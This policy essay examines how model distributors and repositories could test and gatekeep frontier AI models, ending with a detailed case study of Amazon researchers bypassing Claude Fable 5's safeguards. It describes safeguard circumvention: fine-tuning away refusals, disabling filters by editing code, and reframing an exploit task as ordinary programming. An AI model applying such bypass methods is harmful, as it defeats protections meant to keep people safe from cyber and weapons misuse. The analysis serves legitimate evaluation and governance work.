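A user fine-tunes Osprey on a few thousand examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests, then uploads the result to a repository as Osprey-Raw. The repository can't run a full threshold test on every upload. It could instead apply a rule that an altered copy inherits its parent's rating, but not the evidence about its parent's safeguards. Osprey-Raw would then count as over the threshold, like Osprey, and the repository would have to check whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

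In an automated test of 200 dangerous requests, Osprey refuses 180 and Osprey-Raw refuses four. A cloud company could partly make up for Osprey-Raw's low refusal rate with a filter, but a repository can't control what users do with a download. Kamachee and colleagues note that users could turn off the safety filter in Stable Diffusion, an image model, by editing the code that ran it. The repository must therefore either remove Osprey-Raw or give it only to researchers it has vetted. After GPT-4chan, Hugging Face's staff could not find a reliable way to limit access to vetted researchers, so removal is the safer default.

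The user might not have named Osprey as the parent. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in a standard way which models influenced their own, and they suggest cryptographically signed model cards and records that follow a model from one version to the next. Developers could also build identifying marks into the weights, but Srikumar and colleagues warn that skilled users may be able to remove them. If somebody uploads Osprey-Raw again under another name, a checksum will identify an exact copy but not one that has been trained a little further. Repositories could share lists of the models they remove, which might have helped Hugging Face recognise the 5,000 models that Civitai had banned.

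Removing Osprey-Raw achieves little if Osprey itself stays available, because anyone with some time and skill could repeat the fine-tuning. Under the trigger, the repository should have assessed Osprey first, including a copy without refusal training. If it concluded that Osprey was too dangerous to offer, it would have to remove a popular model that other sites still carried.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles still reduce harm. They point to Stable Diffusion 2, whose developer filtered sexual images out of its training data. Civitai listed only 186 explicit versions of it, compared with 37,075 of Stable Diffusion 1. This shows that obstacles affect which model people use, but it is weaker evidence that total harm fell, because many people kept using the older model. An attacker who wanted biological advice might also switch to another model, if one of similar ability was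 available.

### Developer errors, small hosts and paperwork

A distributor that relies on a developer's rating also inherits the developer's mistakes. In the earlier hypothetical example, the developer's test missed 20 of 100 dangerous models, and a second test by the distributor reduced that to eight. If the distributor instead accepts every rating, it sells all 20 as ordinary models.

Spot checks would recover some of the loss. Suppose the distributor tests a random quarter of the models that developers rate as safe, and its test again catches 60 per cent of the dangerous ones. On average it finds

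20 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 3

which leaves 17. It would do better to test the quarter with the highest general ability. If 15 of the 20 missed models were in that group, it would find

15 × 0.60 = 9

and leave 11. The distributor would get three-quarters of the benefit of testing every model for a quarter of the work. The result depends on the two companies' errors being independent and on dangerous models being among the most capable, but the second assumption is reasonable, and Microsoft relies on it for its own screening. Hyperscalers should therefore include these spot checks in their frameworks. They could also publish how often they disagreed with a developer's rating, which would show whether that developer deserved their trust.

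Smaller hosts could not do this. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023, when its site had an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month. Suppose a site of that size gets 1,000 uploads a week, automated checks flag 5 per cent of them, and each flagged upload takes two hours to review. Reviewing them would take 100 hours a week, or two to three full-time reviewers. If the site checks only models descended from a parent model over a threshold, and these make up a tenth of uploads, the work falls to ten hours a week.

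Even ten hours would be enough only for simple checks, not for a biology test. Gorwa and Veale propose sharing the work with outside experts. A small host could accept a larger repository's assessment of a parent model, or decline to distribute strong unrated models until someone had tested them. Having few staff should not by itself reduce a host's duties, since such a host can still have a large audience, as Civitai did. Cost is also a poor excuse for the largest repository, Hugging Face, which investors including Google and Amazon valued at about $4.5 billion in 2023.

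The risk of turning a safety limit into paperwork is harder to deal with. Under a threshold framework, the company at least promises to stop at a certain point. A distributor could collect a file for every model, approve every model and say it had followed its framework. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that forced disclosure often fails to inform consumers, and that companies can use safety documents to look responsible without reducing any risk. They reply that model cards are for technical readers, who can make better use of them.

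That reply is not very convincing. Their own survey found that popular models were no better documented than others, so expert readers don't seem to have made developers write better cards. A file is more likely to work if the distributor must refuse to list a model when an important part is missing, and if its testers can check the developer's claims. A distributor could confirm the checksum and repeat a sample of the attack prompts within a day. If a hyperscaler's published figures showed that it had listed dozens of models over a threshold and never refused, restricted or delayed one, customers and regulators would have good reason to suspect that its approval was automatic.

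## What a distributor can measure

Hyperscalers should repeat threshold tests only if they would learn something from the results. That depends on the testers' skill, but even more on their access to the model. For a partner's closed model, the developer largely decides how much access the testers get. For an open-weight model, a distributor can examine almost everything except the training history.

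### Four levels of access

Most outside testers can do little more than send a model prompts and read its answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. With grey-box access, testers can also fine-tune the model and see some of its internal workings, and with white-box access they can see and change all of them.

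Black-box access includes both the ordinary product and a copy without refusal training, which can get very different scores on the same threshold test. The table therefore divides black-box access into three levels and combines the other two categories.

| Access | What testers can establish | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries, as a customer | Whether the product's safeguards stop the attacks they try; that the model has an ability, if it demonstrates it | What the model could do if the safeguards failed |
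| Queries with the filters off | Whether the filters or the model itself stopped an answer | What the model could do if it didn't refuse |
| A version without refusal training | How much prompting and tools can draw out | What further training would add |
| Full weights | What the model can do after fine-tuning, and how easily its refusals come off | Whether it memorised the test questions, unless the developer helps |

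A distributor that plans to replace the developer's filters needs to test the model with those filters off to learn how much its own filters must block. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, testers should fine-tune it too.

Selling a model doesn't guarantee a distributor any of the deeper levels of access. Microsoft says Anthropic operates the service that answers Claude requests in Foundry, so Microsoft's testers may have no more access than a customer unless Anthropic grants it. Anthropic could do so without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers let outsiders run deeper tests through a special interface or on the developer's premises.

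Testers also need time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, outside evaluators should normally have at least 20 business days. But Charnock and colleagues note that two of the groups that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had less than a week. In a week, testers can run existing question sets and find obvious weaknesses, but they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. To finish a full test by launch day, a cloud company would need the model about four weeks earlier.

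### Why a low score does not clear a model

Suppose a distributor gives Heron 100 biology questions through the ordinary service. Heron answers 30 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declines the other 65. If c is the share it answers correctly and r the share it declines, its score without refusals, a, must lie in the range

c ≤ a ≤ c + r

which here runs from 30 to 95 per cent. The developer's trigger is 60 per cent, so the test can't show which side of it Heron is on. The upper limit isn't firm either, because a search engine or fine-tuning might correct some of the wrong answers. A model may also give a vague answer without openly declining, and testers could mistake that for ignorance.

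SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the developers' frameworks, couldn't finish a cyberattack benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The refusals are good evidence about the model's safeguards but almost no evidence about its hacking ability.

High scores are more informative. If Heron answered 65 newly written questions correctly through the ordinary service, it would be over the trigger however many others it declined. A distributor with ordinary access can also clear a weak model. A model that attempts all 100 questions and gets 15 right has an r of zero, and better elicitation would have to quadruple its score to reach the trigger. But the distributor can't clear a strong model that refuses most of the test, and the leading partner models are likely to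 be like this.

A low score is much more convincing when testers have tried hard to raise it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models as open weights in August 2025, its researchers trained copies to be as dangerous as possible. They trained one on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that both still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level for biological risk.

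### How Amazon tested its own models

Amazon has published threshold tests of two of its Nova models, which show how much work a hyperscaler does to test a model it fully controls. Krishna and colleagues reported on Nova Premier in 2025, and Krishna, Memelli and colleagues published *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* in January 2026. Both papers cover the three risks in Amazon's framework and combine automated benchmarks with tests by people.

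| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Answer 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Answer 408 similar questions | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Fix an error in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | Find and correct such errors without multiple-choice options | 11% | 23% | 24% |
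| Virology Capabilities Test | Solve problems in difficult virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, without hints | Solve 40 hacking challenges | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench, with hints | Solve the same challenges in guided steps | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Amazon hired Nemesys Insights to study the weapons risks. For Nova Premier, Nemesys wrote 120 biology prompts and had three experts score each answer. The model refused 17 per cent of the prompts, partly deflected 18 per cent and directly answered the other 65 per cent (78 prompts), including 44 prompts that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability necessary but not sufficient for crossing the biological threshold.

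Nemesys ran an uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 people, measuring how much the model improved what they could do. Nemesys found that the model was below the overall threshold but meaningfully improved participants' work on the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. The benchmarks, which are almost entirely about biology and chemistry, would probably not have shown this improvement. Amazon responded to the study with better filters and more monitoring on the radiological topics.

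Amazon's security staff ran the cyber tests. They tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that would escape detection, and to find since-fixed flaws in old versions of open-source software. They connected Nova 2.0 Lite to Hack The Box, a training service with simulated company networks, and let it work alone, then with extra information, then alongside a person. The model brought only a marginal improvement, and only in cloud security. Amazon judged both models below the cyber threshold.

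To test AI research ability, Amazon ran both models on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and sent transcripts to the nonprofit METR. METR rescored Nova Premier's work on six tasks and found every solution either broken or much worse than the reference solutions. It concluded that neither model had crossed the threshold.

The verdicts rest heavily on judgement, because Krishna and colleagues don't give a score at which either model would have failed. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29 per cent on the virology test, above the 22.1 per cent that expert virologists average with internet access, yet Amazon placed the model below the threshold. Amazon may well be right, since answering questions about experiments is much easier than producing and deploying a weapon.

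Some of the tests measured the safeguards as well as the ability. Krishna and colleagues report that a content filter blocked Nova Premier before it could finish its attack in one hacking challenge. METR noticed that filters were on during a set of simulated research scenarios and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards disabled. Neither paper describes testing a copy without refusal training, which Amazon could have made because it trained the models.

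### Which of these tests would work on a partner's model

The benchmarks are the easiest part to repeat, because most of the questions are public and a computer does most of the scoring. But refusals and memorised answers could distort a partner model's scores, as in the Heron example. The Hack The Box exercise has a similar problem, because Anthropic's classifiers might stop Claude Fable 5's work before the model reached the limit of its ability.

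An uplift study would be more useful to a distributor, even with all the safeguards on, because it would then measure how much the product helps an attacker, which is what the distributor is responsible for. If the study found a gap like the radiological one, the distributor could fix it with its own filters, as Amazon did. But recruiting hundreds of participants is expensive, so a distributor could do this for only a few models.

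A distributor has little reason to repeat the AI research test. A developer can use a new model to speed up its own research long before a cloud company sells it, so the distributor's test would usually come too late. Before judging Nova 2.0 Lite, METR accounted for this delay by getting information from Amazon that limited how long the model could have been in internal use before release. It also got information that helped rule out a score badly lowered by poor elicitation. A distributor would have to get the same facts from the model's developer.

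METR's review of Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite is a useful example for distributors. METR based its verdict mainly on Amazon's results and transcripts, not on its own tests. A hyperscaler could review a partner's transcripts in the same way, without an unprotected copy of the model. A careful reader can spot a failure caused by a filter, a broken tool or a refusal, and ask the developer to run the test again. But this only works if the developer provides a fair selection of transcripts, and reviewers can't learn from them about anything the developer never tested.

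### The safety rankings in Microsoft's Foundry

Microsoft already runs safety tests on many models from other developers. It says that since June 2025, customers have been able to use Foundry's safety leaderboards to look for the safest model at a given level of quality, or the best model above a chosen level of safety. These leaderboards are the closest thing to a test across a whole catalogue, but they measure something different from a capability threshold.

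Three of the five rankings use HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful material on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. The score is the share of requests for which the model produces the material, so lower is better. Microsoft turns off its own filters for this test and doesn't use jailbreaks. A low score shows that a model refuses plain requests, but not that it would resist an attacker or that it lacks the knowledge to help one. Another ranking tests whether models can recognise hate speech, which is unrelated to the thresholds.

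The remaining ranking is more relevant because it uses WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test that Amazon also used, where a higher score is worse. Microsoft leaves its default filters on, but they probably make little difference because they don't target biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

Even so, a WMDP score is a weak substitute for a threshold test. Amazon's three Nova models scored within two points of one another on WMDP's biology questions but ranged from 15 to 30 per cent on the virology test, a difference that a distributor looking only at WMDP would have missed. Microsoft also averages the scores for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, while frameworks set a separate threshold for each risk. A model that scored 90 per cent on biology and 60 on the other two would get the same average as one that scored 70 on all three, although its knowledge of biology would be much more worrying.

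Microsoft doesn't present the rankings as threshold tests. It warns that no single public benchmark can represent a system's full safety, and that benchmarks can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The rankings could still be part of a first screen that takes little work, much like the general benchmarks Microsoft uses to decide which of its own models need a closer look.

The rankings also prioritize models that Microsoft sells directly. Microsoft says it has evaluated those models under its responsible AI standards but has not evaluated the others in Foundry, which include open models from Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude, one of the most capable model families on the platform. Its red-teaming of OpenAI's models therefore doesn't extend to its whole catalogue.

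A newer ranking has similar limits. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduces the independent testing firm's safety index and a list of risks the firm drew up with Microsoft and NVIDIA. Models score higher on the index for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects. Unlike Foundry's HarmBench rankings, the index includes common jailbreaks. One of its five tests is FORTRESS, by the data company Scale AI. Scale AI says FORTRESS tests safeguards, while WMDP and the virology test measure what a model knows.

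Artificial Analysis tests closed models on their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself, without added filters. Its scores are therefore a good guide to the models a distributor starts with, but not to how well the distributor's own filters work.

### CAISI's tests of open-weight models

A distributor that hosts an open-weight model is in much the same position as CAISSI, the US government centre that published its 2026 model assessments under its former name, CAISI. Both can download the weights of a model they did not train. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much an outsider can measure.

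CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then ran public and private benchmarks, and some of the results appear here with the scores of three American models.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
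| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into working attacks) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language; private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

The models score similarly on GPQA Diamond, a well-known public test, but very differently on PortBench, whose questions CAISI keeps secret. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on its private software test. This is good evidence that outsiders should write their own test questions, although a developer has more reason to overstate a model's ability when advertising it than when reporting on its dangers.

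To compare models that had taken different tests, CAISI used a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91 per cent chance (odds of ten to one). On this scale, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

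Whether GLM-5.2 refused harmful requests depended heavily on how CAISI made them. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking questions, even with a jailbreak, but never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks step by step in ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber ability or safeguards, so a cloud company could not have relied on the developer for them.

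CAISI had access to the weights but did not run the strongest possible test. It left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place and did not fine-tune the model to raise its scores. It described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. In biology, it checked whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The assessment is therefore a good comparison of cyber ability, but it can't show whether GLM-5.2 has crossed a biological threshold.

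Other testers reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2's cyber ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks and closer to Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. The security company Irregular, in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also placed it in a similar range to Opus 4.6 but found it less reliable.

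This agreement is stronger evidence for the comparison than for the upper limit of the model's abilities. UK AISI said it had made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance and had probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI didn't fine-tune the model either, so both may have missed the same hidden ability. A hyperscaler would learn more by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 than by running the same benchmarks a fourth time.

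### Whether shared public tests would be enough

If a government centre tested each important model once and published the result, distributors would have much less reason to run threshold tests of their own. The centre would have no competing model to sell, and the few available experts would have to do the work only once. It might also get better access to closed models. For the GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI had access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their filters disabled, but with their refusal training still in place.

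Governments have started to build parts of such a system. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). According to NIST, CAISI also agreed to help the US government's purchasing agency evaluate models during procurement. This arrangement is close to what a distributor needs, because the buyer gets the results while deciding whether to take the model.

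Test results can go out of date quickly, which is a bigger problem for distributors than for most other readers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and NIST published its assessment on 17 July. By mid-August, Z.ai had a successor, GLM-5.3. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5. Using a combined index of cyber tests, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. But a distributor relying on the July assessment would have had an outdated picture of the strongest open-weight model within weeks.

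Government testers can work faster if they test less. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American centres published joint results on 23 July, so a cloud company could read them before it could download the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. But it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The centres tested only the model's cyber abilities, and the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

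A public test may also cover a different version from the one a distributor sells. For example, CAISI's assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 and DeepSeek V4 in 2026 give only some idea of what Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on Bedrock can do.

A public test also cannot establish how well a model's safeguards work on every platform. CAISI warned that results from services run by Z.ai and other hosts might differ from those on its own servers, especially for security and safeguards. Distributors would still have to test their own safeguards.

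In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the models' behaviour and security could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations might not detect. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, is hard to find by sending prompts alone. Distributors that hold the weights can also examine them directly and scan the files for malware, which Microsoft says people can hide inside a model.

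Distributors could afford the computing for shared tests. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack using GLM-5.2 cost about $46, or $460 for ten attempts. The simulated networks are harder to obtain because experts have to build them. Governments could keep those networks and their own private question sets in one place and use them to test models that hyperscalers already host, before the models go on sale. The hyperscalers would provide the computing and early access, and government testers would judge the results.

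This would be better than three hyperscalers building separate capability tests, as long as the public testers covered biology as well as hacking and used versions without refusal training. Until they do, a hyperscaler should test the capabilities of strong open-weight models that nobody else has assessed properly. For a partner's closed model, it should ask for the developer's transcripts and a version without safeguards, and it should not treat a low score from ordinary access as evidence that the model is safe.

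## Amazon's test of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a partner model that AWS was selling on Bedrock. The US government acted on their report, and within days the model was unavailable everywhere. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model. Amazon had tested the model's safeguards, not the limits of its ability, and nobody had agreed in advance how bad a result would have to be to justify withdrawing the model.

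### From release to withdrawal

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected companies and government partners so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme that includes Amazon. Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale, including through AWS.

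Much of Fable 5's protection came from classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that government testers, private groups and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. But CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's report that Britain's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended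 it to longer tasks within days.

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes the best public description of Amazon's test, by Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who read the report. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems. The researchers got around the refusal by presenting the task as ordinary programming work and doing several further steps by hand. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 then found a number of flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

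Much of what is known about the next two days comes from unnamed people quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, also reports contact between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials. The government's order is better documented, as a US official confirms in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department sent it.

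| Date (Eastern time) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Anthropic, on the record |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about its report | Anonymous sources in Axios |
| 11 June, evening, to 12 June, morning | At least five other companies call officials too | Axios, without named sources |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | Anonymous official in Axios |
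| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models | Anonymous Anthropic source in Axios |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export control order | Anthropic, on the record |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access | Axios |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | Anthropic, on the record |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic, on the record |
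| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, and soon afterwards on the clouds | Anthropic and *Fable's Return and Fallout* |

Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied only to foreign nationals but barred all of them from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

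None of these accounts mentions Amazon taking Fable 5 off Bedrock before the order. Amazon could have stopped selling the model while Anthropic investigated, which would have protected its own platform without affecting anyone else's customers. If the sources are right, Amazon went to the government while it was still selling the model.

### How serious the finding was

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Its staff tested other models on the same flaws, and many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify them. Every model they tested could also write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had unlocked work in the safety margin, which the classifiers block even though it is unlikely to be dangerous, and had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

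Moussouris broadly agreed. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report", because the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders ask every day. In a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026), she said the model had worked as intended. She said Anthropic had given her the report but was not paying her. Her opinion is therefore useful outside support, though Anthropic chose whom to ask.

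The safeguards were not quite "working as intended", however. Fable 5 refused the direct request, so they were meant to stop at least some of this work, and rewording the request got past them. Anthropic's list of blocked uses, published after the model returned, classes finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk but developing exploits as high-risk. Anthropic says it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically. The exploit in Amazon's report therefore probably shows that the safeguards failed, even if Haiku could have written it too.

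Officials have given much less of their case in public. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An administration official said that other models did not count as national security threats because they had not reached the level set by Mythos. If this was the government's reasoning, it was worried about what the model could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic was looking at how much the bypass had let through.

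The government had reasonable grounds to investigate urgently. A technique that works on easy flaws might also work on difficult ones, and a comparison with weaker models on easy flaws wouldn't show whether it does. Officials may also have known more than the public does. CNAS refers to reports that several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

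But the public evidence does not justify a worldwide withdrawal. The order gave no details of the threat, and nobody has since published an example of the bypass producing something that weaker models could not. Other leading models have also had serious weaknesses in their safeguards. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. In July, *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks appeared at least as severe as the ones that led to the controls on Fable 5. Withdrawing every model with comparable weaknesses would leave few on the market.

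### Amazon's public position

Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that it called the White House. A spokesperson told Axios that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that Amazon does not share the details. This suggests that officials approached Amazon, while Axios's sources say Amazon made the first approach. Both could be true, since officials may have had further questions after Amazon first called.

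When the controls ended, Amy Herzog, Amazon Web Services' chief information security officer, published a post titled *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. She wrote that Amazon's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections and that the new version would not give adversaries significant new security capabilities. She also welcomed Anthropic's proposal for rating jailbreaks. The post does not discuss Amazon's original test or explain why the company thought the result was urgent.

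Herzog wrote that the most important aim of safeguards was to keep adversaries from using these models for deep vulnerability research. By that standard, the reported bypass was minor, unless Amazon had evidence that it also worked on harder problems.

### The new classifier

With the government's involvement, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

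An attacker can try more than once, though. If 1 per cent of attempts got through, and each attempt was independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

This is the upper end of Anthropic's figure, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Besides the classifier, monitoring can catch someone who repeats a blocked request, and Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days partly for that purpose. But the 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, and a different technique might succeed more often.

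CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the government forced it off the market. But this account comes from the company under investigation, so it is weaker evidence than a published assessment like CAISI's report on GLM-5.2.

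Some independent evidence supports it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, compared the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions in July. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but testers got past those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. British testers had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards, so a good result here means only that a model resisted these particular attacks.

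The new classifier made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days, users were complaining about restricted coding tasks and blocked answers to basic biology questions. Those interrupted included programmers trying to fix their own software, as Moussouris had warned.

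### A safeguard test

Amazon's researchers tested a safeguard by looking for a way to make Fable 5 do something it had refused to do. Known and planted flaws suit this kind of test because the researchers can tell at once whether the model has found them.

The same flaws would be a poor measure of Fable 5's full ability. The model might remember a known flaw from its training data, and a planted flaw may be much easier to find than one that experts have overlooked for years. A capability test would have used difficult, unfamiliar code and as few safeguards as possible. Including Mythos in the comparison brought Amazon's test closer to this. Amazon had access to Mythos through Glasswing, but few other distributors would have had it.

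A capability test would have added little, because Anthropic already said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It had put strong safeguards on Fable 5 for that reason. Customers and officials needed to know whether those safeguards kept users from accessing the dangerous part of that ability, and Amazon tested this only on a small set of fairly easy tasks.

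### No threshold for a failed safeguard

Amazon's finding did not meet any published capability threshold. Amazon's own cyber threshold covers only Amazon's models. It also concerns new vulnerabilities and automated attacks, but the flaws in the report were known or planted, and the researchers did part of the work by hand. The finding fell even further short of OpenAI's "High" level, which covers start-to-finish attacks. Anthropic no longer had a cyber threshold.

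These thresholds would not have settled the matter anyway. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that they determine when a model needs extra safeguards. Fable 5 was already past that stage, and the thresholds do not specify how badly the safeguards must fail before the company restricts or withdraws the model.

The government had not published a threshold either. The official's remark about the level set by Mythos comes closest, but it concerns which models would worry the government, not which jailbreaks would justify an order. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon could have known on 9 June what result would lead to a recall.

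### A channel without a procedure

Amazon and Anthropic already had a formal way to share information about jailbreaks. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* says the group's members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee on 4 June that the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members had used the agreement to share collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

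It isn't publicly known whether Amazon used this channel for Fable 5, or whether it told Anthropic about the bypass before calling officials. The complaint that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated implies that somebody told Anthropic about it before the order. But Anthropic's source says the government gave no details when it demanded the shutdown at 1 pm. Both accounts can be true only if Anthropic had heard about the bypass some other way, or if officials were vague in the morning's talks.

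Even if Amazon did use the channel, an agreement to share information would not have been enough to handle an urgent disagreement. Amazon and Anthropic would also have needed to know how quickly Anthropic had to respond, who would decide if they disagreed about the danger, and when Amazon should go to the government.

The government had no settled process for receiving reports of jailbreaks. CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency collect new jailbreaks, reproduce them and try them on models across the industry before officials choose a response. Trying the June jailbreak on other models would have directly tested Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same work. Reproducing the jailbreak would probably have taken a few days at most, and the government could have asked Anthropic for a temporary block in the meantime.

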